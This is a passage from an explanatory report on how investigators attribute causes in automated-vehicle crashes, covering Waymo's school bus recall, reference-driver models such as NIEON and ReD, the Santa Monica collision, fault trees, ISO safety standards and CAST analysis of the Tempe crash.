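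Such results apply to a narrow set of situations. SimLingo, a third network, got through narrower gaps than any other network when the obstacles were a vending machine and street barriers, but needed the widest gap when they were parked cars. An investigator should therefore vary the scene of the actual incident rather than rely on a network's general record with obstacles.

### Waymo and the school buses

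Developers can test an attribution on real streets by repairing the suspected cause. If they have found the cause, the incidents should stop after the repair.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were passing school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. An existing feature made the cars move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could misclassify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and reported no collisions. It updated all the affected cars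 between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo's software fix, and it will assess the fix and the causes of the later incidents. A recall query is a request for answers, so opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

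"Most" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, roughly 80% of them would have come after the fix, even allowing for school holidays. If the actual share after the fix was just over half, the rate may have fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA treats the total number as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the truth is closer to no change or to a drop of that size.

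Figures from Austin, Texas, suggest that the fix helped at best partly. In a November letter, the city's school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance of November 5, though some of those cars may not have had the update yet. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The pace had slowed, but the period included the winter holidays.

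Waymo's diagnosis is more likely to have been right for only some incidents than wrong for all of them, because the fault it described is specific and the timing fits. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by December 1. Waymo's recall report, filed nine days later, linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of the Austin citations needed another explanation.

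The fix was also a poor test of the diagnosis. Waymo blamed the new prediction method, but the fix it described changed the car's priorities so that staying still for a school bus came before getting out of the way. The same update included other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, so even if the incidents had stopped immediately, nobody outside Waymo could have told which change was responsible.

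In a later incident, on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A human agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car correctly, so this incident does not count against Waymo's account of the original fault. The agent's answer was wrong and probably decisive, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send the car past a bus loading students. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that the location or local habits also played a part.

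The NTSB has not published a probable cause for this or the other Austin cases. Its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered as they did, and one incident cannot show how often remote staff were involved. The NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

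Better reporting could have raised the later count too, since schools, police and journalists were by then looking for such incidents. Detection depends heavily on cameras. The bus in the January incident had exterior cameras that filmed passing vehicles. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, which could mean the cars behaved better there or nobody was recording them. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects many unseen cases in places where buses have no such cameras.

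Waymo's reply has the same weakness, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The reply is still some evidence, since Austin was watching closely and had been issuing citations regularly. If the incidents did stop in March, the cause was probably later changes rather than the November fix.

To choose between these explanations, NHTSA would need to sort the later incidents by whether the car never stopped, moved off by itself or moved off on remote advice. It would also need to know how many times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus, and it would need replays of the incidents with the software from before and after the fix.

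Waymo could have prevented further incidents without knowing which explanation was right, by halting service while children were getting on and off buses. Austin's school district asked for this, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a later recall over construction zones, Waymo (2026) did restrict freeway driving until it had identified and dealt with the root causes.

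## What would a careful driver have done?

Investigators can also replace the whole controller with a reference driver, a computer model of a competent human, and rerun the incident. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the machine fell short of a human standard. If the reference driver crashes too, the machine may have done as well as anyone could expect. Because the test replaces the whole controller, it cannot show which part failed.

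A faulty machine can pass this test. In the example of the car and the van, suppose the reference driver takes 1.4 seconds to start braking and has the same weak brakes. This driver covers 21 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 12.4 m/s, while the actual car hit her at 9.7 m/s. The model passes, although it took twice as long to react as it should have. But a reference driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds hits her at about 8.1 m/s, so the model fails. The result therefore depends heavily on the reaction time that designers choose for the reference driver.

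### The driver in Regulation 157

To be approved under UN Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system must keep risks as low as "a competent and careful human driver" could wherever the rule sets no specific requirement, according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. An annex describes two models of such a driver. One reacts when measurements such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead cross fixed thresholds. The other uses fuzzy logic to grade how dangerous a situation is.

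Regulators use driver models for three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system has to avoid it too. If the simulated driver crashes, the system only has to make the crash less severe.

Neither model closely matches how people drive. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both on 38 near-crashes from a large US study of everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in and the real driver avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. A manufacturer judged by that model could call those three crashes unpreventable, although the real drivers had prevented them. The other model reacted much earlier than people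 do, so anyone using it as the standard would sometimes blame a machine for a crash that few humans could have avoided.

### NIEON and ReD

Reaction time is easy to measure in a laboratory, where a light comes on and a person presses a pedal. On the road, it is often unclear when to start timing, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out. A car in the next lane may drift for two seconds before anyone could tell that it was changing lanes. Waymo's researchers start timing when events begin to contradict what a driver would normally expect.

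Waymo's NIEON model represents a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no such person exists, because all drivers look away sometimes. NIEON is therefore a demanding standard for attention, although its reactions are no faster than a human's.

NIEON mainly predicts when a driver will react, while its successor, ReD (Reference Driver), also predicts what the driver will do. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe how ReD works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow, so the driver misses small changes far away. The program then projects many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic rules, and checks how well the driver's current plan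 would turn out. A plan likely to end in a crash has a high value of what the researchers call surprise. The program adds up this value over time, and when the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver drops the plan and looks for a better one, which may involve braking, steering or both.

In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked. The simulated driver behind took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to respond and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The total was 1.4 seconds, the same reaction time that lets the slow model in the example pass. With shorter gaps, ReD reacted in about 1 second.

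Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human data in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Human data |
|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Earlier studies of reaction times, and recordings of real driving |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | A driving simulator study in Leeds, with 21 or 22 people in each of three versions |
| A car turns right into the driver's path without giving way | A driving simulator study in Guelph, Canada, with 26 people in each of two versions |

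They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two rows and then ran it on the junction scenario without further changes. Its typical reaction times there were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, which is good evidence that the model captures something general about how people respond to other cars.

All three scenarios involve only vehicles. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs more visual cues to represent a pedestrian stepping into the street, and more work on road users hidden behind objects. Waymo says ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of a conflict. The comparisons with human data did not test this, because each began with another driver doing something dangerous.

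ReD also reproduces human failures. Most people in the Leeds study crashed when the oncoming car headed straight at them, and ReD crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 52%. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every collision in the harder version of the junction scenario, where people often crashed. These human limits make ReD realistic, but investigators who used it to judge a robotaxi that had hit an oncoming car in this way would usually excuse the robotaxi on the grounds that a human would have crashed too.

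The ReD model gives a fair answer if the question is what people would have done. Waymo also calls it a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, but the researchers fitted it to how people drove in experiments, not to how carefully they should have driven. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, whose cars the model will help to judge. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine these choices.

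### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Waymo's researchers have also compared their system directly with NIEON. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. They put each driver in the role of the responder, the road user who has to react to someone else's dangerous move.

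| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of the six collisions it didn't avoid less severe. Waymo's system left 7% of the injury risk, less than half of the 16% that remained with NIEON.

Sixteen cases are too few to establish that Waymo's system prevents more collisions than NIEON. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in every event, so NIEON presumably never avoided a collision that Waymo's system did not. If so, their collision outcomes differed in only two cases, and Waymo's system would do better in both one time in four even if the two were equally good. The injury result is somewhat stronger. It can apply only to events in which at least one of them crashed, about six in total, but Waymo's system had the lower risk in all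 of them.

The cases all come from crashes between human road users in one city, so they cannot include mistakes that only software makes, such as the Cruise robotaxi driving off with a pedestrian underneath it. Each comparison also started with the conflict already under way, so it measured only how well the two drivers responded.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, an earlier study by the same group (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), suggests how much this leaves out. The researchers simulated Waymo's system in place of people involved in 72 fatal crashes in Chandler. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the person who had made the dangerous move, and 82% when it replaced the person responding to it. The researchers concluded that staying out of conflicts is very important, but warned that running each case only once, from police reports alone,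 could give variable results.

### Santa Monica, 2026

An empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. on Friday, January 23. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north on 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign.

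The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue through the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went round the front of the vehicle and ran across the road, between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), written days after the crash, describes her running from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's account draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. NHTSA also notes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

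The car braked hard from 17 mph (27 km/h) and hit the pedestrian near its front right headlight, at under 6 mph by Waymo's account. She had come from the car's left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo remote agent in Michigan called 911. The Santa Monica police, in a statement carried by WHMI, said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

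Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* defends the car by comparing it with a fully attentive human driver. The company says its "peer-reviewed model" showed that such a driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph in the same situation. Waymo called the car's lower impact speed a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

The post does not name the model, but the figure almost certainly came from NIEON. In the copy of the statement in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the words "peer-reviewed model" link to an article on benchmarking that Waymo published in September 2022, the year it introduced NIEON, and ReD was not published until June 2026. Peer review of the model does not cover this replay. Waymo's post does not give the distance at which the girl came into view, or the simulated human's reaction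 time or braking rate. Neither does Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026).

The three speeds that Waymo did publish allow a rough check. If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 7.5 m/s², Waymo's car braked over about 3.4 m and the simulated human over about 1.2 m. The human therefore started braking only about 0.28 seconds later, which is a plausible difference in reaction time between a computer and an attentive person. But if the human had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would have been about 12 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16 mph.

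### When the replay starts

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that models like NIEON start with the child's appearance and leave out whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before that. He does not dispute that the car reacted quickly, but he writes that a child stepping out between vehicles is routine at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the drop-off or taken a different route.

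Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed mattered. A car that approaches more slowly, with the same reaction time, covers less ground before it brakes and so has at least as much room for braking. Waymo's car had enough room to slow from 17 to 6 mph. Because braking distance depends on the square of speed, the same room is enough for a complete stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had approached at 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This holds for any reaction time and any constant braking rate, as long as they are the same in both runs and she comes into view at the same distance. If she instead steps out at the same time as in the real incident, the slower car is further away and has even more room to stop.

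The same change also greatly changes the result for the human driver. If the driver reacts in 1.0 second and brakes at 7.5 m/s², Waymo's figure of 14 mph implies that the girl came into view about 8.8 m ahead.

| Approach speed | Result for an attentive human |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 25 mph, before braking begins |
| 17 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits at 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops about 1.5 m short |

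The reaction time is an assumption, but any value between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds gives much the same pattern if the distance is adjusted to fit Waymo's figure.

Waymo's car did better than an attentive human driving at 17 mph would have, but worse than one driving at 12 mph. It did far better than a driver at 25 mph, the speed limit where the crash happened. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor quoted by KQED, says Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, while many people do not.

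A replay that begins when the girl appears can't settle which of these drivers is the right comparison, because it takes the approach speed as given. There is a strong case for starting earlier here. The car had just stopped outside the school, and the queue, the children and the crossing guard were all signs that a child might run out. But an earlier start also leaves investigators to choose what speed would have been careful. Koopman does not specify one, and someone who already knows that a child ran out can always pick a speed low enough to prevent the collision. Investigators could reduce the effect of hindsight by measuring how fast attentive drivers pass the school on other mornings. They would still have to decide whether usual behaviour is careful enough, as courts do in negligence cases.

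The speed limit is only a partial guide. The crash happened about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had recently turned at a junction and may still have been accelerating. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph before braking by accelerating gently, at about 0.7 m/s². The car's speed log would show which is true.

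Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants Waymo to release its video. She told Axios that it would provide context, including what the child was doing before she emerged. If the car's sensors could detect a door opening or a child moving behind the queue, a careful driver might have had a warning well before she stepped out, and a fair replay would have to include that warning.

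NHTSA opened its investigation on January 28 to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's cars should behave in and around school zones, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The agency asked Waymo for video starting 30 seconds before contact, the paths the software had predicted for other road users, and every relevant simulation. At 17 mph, a car travels about 230 m in 30 seconds, so the request covers the approach as well as the reaction. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. NHTSA has not announced a result. The NTSB published its preliminary account on March 3 but has not yet determined a probable cause.

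## What does a fault tree show?

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of lower-level events can produce a harmful event. According to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), the method originated at Bell Laboratories in 1962, Boeing developed it into a practical tool for aerospace, and it now has an international standard, IEC 61025. Engineers mostly draw fault trees before anything has gone wrong, to find weak points in a design, but investigators can also draw one after an accident.

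### A tree for the car and the van

The analyst writes the harmful event at the top, here a collision with the pedestrian, and then works out what it requires. Even with both faults, the car stops in 37.5 m, so it never hits a pedestrian who is visible at 40 m. Without any fault, it stops in 22.5 m, so it never hits one who appears at 28 m. A collision therefore requires both a hidden pedestrian and at least one fault in the car. The analyst joins these two conditions with an AND gate, which means everything below it has to happen.

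Either of two faults is enough on the car's side, because each lengthens the stopping distance to 30 m. They go under an OR gate. The analyst can stop there and treat the hidden pedestrian, the late reaction and the weak brakes as basic events, which the tree does not explain any further:

collision = hidden pedestrian AND (late reaction OR weak brakes)

A cut set is any group of basic events that is enough to cause the event at the top, and a minimal cut set is one from which nothing can be left out. Multiplying out the brackets gives the minimal cut sets:

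collision = (hidden pedestrian AND late reaction) OR (hidden pedestrian AND weak brakes)

*Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) includes an everyday example with the same structure, in which a road trip fails if the phone fails and either the engine or the battery also fails. In the collision tree, all three events together also form a cut set, but it isn't minimal because the collision would still happen without one of the faults.

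The tree depends on which top event the analyst chooses. With one fault, the car hits the pedestrian at 4.5 or 5.5 m/s, depending on the fault, and with both it hits her at 9.7 m/s. If the top event is an impact at more than 8 m/s, the OR gate becomes an AND gate and the only minimal cut set contains all three events, so each fault was necessary. The gate also becomes an AND gate if the pedestrian comes into view at 35 m, because the car can stop in time with either fault alone but not with both.

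### Probabilities before and after the logs

Suppose that when a pedestrian steps into the road, the probability that something has hidden her is 0.01, the probability that the model reacts late is 0.02 and the probability that the brakes are weak is 0.001. If these events are independent, then

probability of a fault = 0.02 + 0.001 − (0.02 × 0.001) = 0.02098

probability of a collision = 0.01 × 0.02098 ≈ 0.00021

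That is about one collision in 4,800 encounters. The model reacted late in 0.02 / 0.02098, or about 95%, of the collisions, and the brakes were weak in 0.001 / 0.02098, or about 5%. These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because about one collision in a thousand involves both faults.

These figures can help an investigator who has just arrived at the scene decide what to check first. They are also useful to the manufacturer, which could prevent about 95% of such collisions by eliminating the late reactions but only about 5% by perfecting the brakes.

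In the example, though, we know from the logs and the inspection that the model reacted late and the brakes were weak, so the probability of each fault is now 100%. The earlier figures measure how common each fault is, not its effect in this collision, so they don't justify assigning 95% of the responsibility to the model's developer. If the manufacturer halved the number of cars with weak brakes, the figure for the brakes would fall to about 2.5%, even though nothing about this car or this collision would have changed.

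### A published tree for Tempe

*Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), commissioned by the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, compares eight methods of analysing collisions, using the Tempe crash as the test case. Its fault tree has three events under the collision: the pedestrian crossed in the wrong place, Volvo's emergency braking did not activate, and the operator intervened too late. Ten basic events are below those, from a small, unlit sign to the operator's eight-hour shifts. Stanton says the tree has only AND gates because it represents a real event.

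That reasoning is mistaken. An AND gate means that an event was necessary, not just that it happened. A tree with only AND gates has a single minimal cut set containing every basic event, so this one implies that a better sign or shorter shifts would each have prevented the death, but nobody has shown that either would have. In the example of the car and the van, the same rule would put the late reaction and the weak brakes under an AND gate because both occurred, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that fixing either one would have prevented the collision. After an incident, investigators can cross out events that did not happen, but they should not change the gates.

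Each gate is a claim about what would have happened if its inputs had been different, and companies made such claims after the Tempe crash. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Volvo argued that its disabled system would have prevented the crash, while Velodyne, which made the lidar, pointed out that its product could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake. The paper suggests that analysts can use fault trees to build parts of a formal causal model and could then test such claims in that model.

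Stanton's tree also omits the driving software's failure to predict where the pedestrian was going. The software appears only as the source of a missing warning. Stanton had only the NTSB's preliminary report, but knew that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and included the misclassification in several of the other analyses.

### Why learned components fit badly

A brake pump wears out in much the same way whatever is in front of the car, so its manufacturer can test many pumps and estimate a failure rate. A learned model has no such stable rate because it fails on particular inputs. Its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, and it changes with the city, the season and the latest software update.

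Suppose the model in the example still reacts late in 2% of all encounters, but in half of those where a vehicle has hidden the pedestrian. The chance of a collision is then about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is 24 times the earlier result. The earlier result was too low because it was calculated as if the hidden pedestrian and the late reaction were independent, even though the tree's structure and the average failure rate were correct.

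Backup sensors raise the same problem. Suppose there is fog in 1% of encounters. The camera and the lidar each miss a pedestrian 30% of the time in fog and 0.1% of the time in clear air, so each misses about 0.4% of pedestrians overall. An analyst who treats the two as independent will expect both to miss in about one encounter in 63,000. But both miss in about one in 1,100, nearly always in fog. Something similar happened in Autoware, where two parallel branches of the perception software missed the same cyclist because the cyclist was right next to a car.

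Thomas's broader complaint is that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, harmful interactions between components, and software errors. An analyst can add any of these as a basic event, but has to think of it first and usually has no sound way to assign it a probability.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) credits Kramer and colleagues with proposing fault trees for learned perception, but objects that a tree structure is too restrictive and that the usual calculation requires independent events. It recommends causal Bayesian networks instead, and tries them on a perception system for automated driving. In such a network, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. Fog can then be a single variable that makes both sensors less reliable.

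The objection to the tree's shape is a little too strong, because the formal definition in *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* lets one event feed several gates. An analyst could therefore add "fog blinds both sensors" with a probability of 0.0009. The network is more convenient when many conditions each have a partial effect, but it needs data on how the sensors perform in fog. Like the tree, it will not include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

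### Trees that keep track of order

An ordinary fault tree does not represent timing. If inspectors find a broken brake line after a collision, the tree counts weak brakes as present whether the line broke before the collision or because of it. Dynamic fault trees can distinguish these cases. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a priority-AND gate, which triggers only if its events happen in a set order, and a simultaneous-AND gate, which triggers only if they happen at the same time. With a priority-AND gate, the broken line would count as contributing to the collision only if it broke first.

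A gate that checks only the order of events is still crude. In Tempe, the software began its one-second delay 1.2 seconds before impact, but the gate would give the same result if the delay had begun ten seconds before impact. An analyst would have to add "too little time remaining" as a separate event, using the kind of calculation that a replay provides.

### Broken, or not good enough

The car industry's safety standards distinguish between a system that malfunctions and one that works as designed but isn't good enough. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It sets target rates for random hardware failures but none for software errors, even in ordinary software. Developers have to prevent those errors through design and testing.

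*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) analyzes a fully automated car. It starts from a hazardous event, the loss of steering control on a highway, and sets the safety goal of preventing it. It then identifies 27 unsafe control actions. In one, the driving software sends no valid path to the motion controller while the car is going too fast, possibly because it has lost contact with a remote server.

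Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The last rating, controllability, is hard to apply when the driver mainly supervises. Monkhouse's thesis on the safety of automated driving lists it among the ideas that need rethinking when a human and a car share control. A designer who assumes that an alert person will step in can rate a hazard as mild, but the person supervising the car in Tempe was watching a phone.

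ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cars that work as their designers intended but are still unsafe. The cause may be an incomplete specification or a performance limit, such as a camera's short range at night. Such a weakness becomes dangerous when a particular feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, exposes it. To follow the standard, developers must search for triggering conditions, including unknown ones, and reduce the risk from them.

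NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla Model S using the company's driver-assistance system hit a truck that was crossing the highway. According to the trade publication Automotive Fleet, the agency found that the system was not designed to identify the truck and could not have done so. The crash therefore did not require any component to fail.

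The standard's terms also fit several incidents from earlier sections:

| Incident | Weakness in the system | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Not designed to identify crossing vehicles | A truck crossing the highway |
| Tempe, 2018 | Discarded an object's earlier positions when its classification changed | A pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, away from a crosswalk |
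| San Francisco, 2023 (the dragging) | Pulled over after an impact without checking for anyone underneath | A pedestrian trapped under the car |
| Simulated roundabout | Braked at a low probability of a red light | A red truck ahead |

Each row is in effect an AND gate with the system and the environment as inputs. The harm required both, so neither the model nor the environment caused such a crash alone. But the blame need not be shared. Trucks cross highways every day, and ISO 21448 makes it the developer's job to anticipate them. The developer has a better excuse when the triggering condition is extremely rare, though under the standard developers must set and justify the level of risk they accept.

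The same symptom can fall under different standards depending on its cause. If the model in the example is slow because its processor has overheated, the delay is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the network needs several camera frames to recognise a half-hidden person, the delay is a performance limit under ISO 21448, and the van creates the triggering condition. Weak brakes fall under ISO 26262 if the cause is a faulty electronic control unit, but worn pads are a mechanical problem that neither standard covers.

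ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends the safety work to training data, measuring a model's performance and monitoring after release. An investigator who suspects that the slow model saw too few half-hidden pedestrians in training could ask for the developer's records of what the data were supposed to include. Those records might show a gap in the data, but not whether the gap contributed to this collision.

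### Which controls failed?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned against "root cause seduction", takes a different view, in which an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits. These controls include software that brakes a car, a supervisor who checks on test drivers and a regulator who issues permits. Each controller acts on the level below and needs information back from it. In the paper that introduced this model, Leveson wrote that the best accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. The method for investigating accidents this way is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory).

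The best argument for CAST comes from accidents in which nothing broke. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* uses the example of Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed because the runway was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The pilots believed they were on the right runway, but construction had changed the route to it and their chart did not show the change. The airport had faxed a notice to the airline, but under the airline's procedures it did not reach the crew. One tired controller was handling both the tower and the radar. The airport had passed its last three inspections. A finding of "pilot error" would be accurate, but it would not correct the chart for the next crew.

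Learned controllers make such accidents more likely, because they can do what their training rewarded and still be unsafe. Cruise's consultants found no hardware or software failure in the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, so a method that looks only for broken parts would not have explained the accident.

A CAST investigation starts by naming the hazard and the safety limit that the system should have kept to. For Tempe, the limit might be that a test car must not hit people crossing the road. Investigators then describe the physical events and draw the control structure, from the car and its operator up to governments and international bodies. At each level, they look for commands that were missing or unsafe, commands that the level below did not carry out properly, and missing information. Stanton applied CAST to Tempe as well:

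| Level | Control failures in Stanton's analysis |
|---|---|
| International bodies and Volvo | No standards for vehicle automation; Volvo allowed Uber to disable its safety system |
| Federal and state government | No rules on risk assessment or testing |
| Industry associations and local government | No standards for road tests; a paved strip that looked like a crossing, with only a small, unlit sign |
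| Uber | Poor training and procedures on phone use; no recognition of the danger in disabling Volvo's system |
| Police and supervisors | Police did not detect the intoxicated pedestrian |
| Car and operator | No warning, no automatic emergency braking, no braking by the operator |
| Surroundings | The pedestrian did not obey the sign; the software misclassified her |

Stanton concluded that controls had failed at every level and that the problems were mainly with control rather than feedback. The NTSB's final report, published eight months later, undermines the second claim. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the recordings of its operators, a clear case of missing feedback.

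The next step is to explain why people acted as they did. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to record four things for each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, their context, and any false beliefs behind them. Stanton's published analysis stops at the table above, but the final report has enough detail to complete the operator's entry. She was responsible for watching the road and taking over, and did neither in time. She was alone on a familiar route and got no timely warning. She probably believed, falsely, that the car would cope.

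The investigation ends with recommendations for each level. For the operator, it suggests a second person in the car and regular checks of the recordings. The NTSB recommended that states be encouraged to require a plan from developers for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. The agency's recommendations therefore resemble the results of a CAST analysis much more than the probable cause it named does. CAST's supporters would see that as telling. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, a short online guide to the method, warns against assuming that an accident has one root cause or even a few "probable causes".

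### Where to stop, and what to tell a court

The entry about the police shows the method's main weakness. If investigators can list the police for not noticing an intoxicated pedestrian, it is hard to see why they should omit the drug dealer. MIT OpenCourseWare's rule is to add a controller only when it helps explain a failure already on the list, but each new controller has its own failures, which can justify adding another. The Comair analysis expanded from the crew to the airline, the chart publisher, the airport and eventually the Federal Aviation Administration, and the same rule could have extended it to Congress, which sets that agency's budget.

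Other methods have the same problem but make it less visible. A fault tree stops wherever the analyst decides to call something a basic event. In the example, one branch ends at "weak brakes", although a garage may have skipped a service to save money. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules*, a blog post about accident investigation, describes the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's observation that people compare an accident with explanations they already know and stop investigating once the match is close enough for their organisation to accept.

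Investigators who want to prevent accidents can stop when the next level up contains nothing that anyone could realistically change. In Tempe, they would keep the unwatched recordings and the missing permit rules but drop the police, who cannot test every pedestrian. This limit also depends on judgement, but investigators can at least state it so that others can dispute it.

CAST poses a different problem for courts, which may have to divide a payment among several defendants. It produces a list without weights, in which a badly lit sign counts the same as disabled brakes. Its supporters regard this as deliberate. "Blame is for the courts," according to MIT OpenCourseWare, and looking for it gets in the way of understanding what happened. That division of labour is reasonable for a safety agency but doesn't help a judge. *What's my role?* notes that Uber settled with the victim's family without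 admitting liability, so no civil court had to face the problem in Tempe.

CAST can still help a court, because a record of who was responsible for a control, what they did and what they knew at the time is close to what a claimant needs to show a duty of care and a breach of it. *A comprehensive accident investigation system for assisted driving vehicles* uses Leveson's accident model to determine fault and allocate responsibility, setting out what investigators should examine about the vehicle, the driver, the road and the environment. It also defines at the outset what data an investigation needs, which is another way of limiting its scope. But a court needs a principle from outside the method to divide damages, because knowing that three controls failed is not enough to determine each party's share.

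It is also unclear whether two teams using CAST on the same crash would reach the same findings. In Stanton's comparison, three experts rated the evidence for the reliability of fault trees as high but gave CAST no rating. They judged CAST complex, slow and dependent on specialists, though it and AcciMap were the only methods compared that covered every level from equipment to government. Overall, the experts preferred AcciMap, which places decisions and events on a map of those levels and joins them with arrows.

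Those ratings are opinions rather than measurements. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, the academic version by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, used three of its four authors as the experts, and they had only one crash to go on. Two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap. The high rating for fault trees is also hard to reconcile with the concern, raised in the same paper, that different analysts may build different trees.

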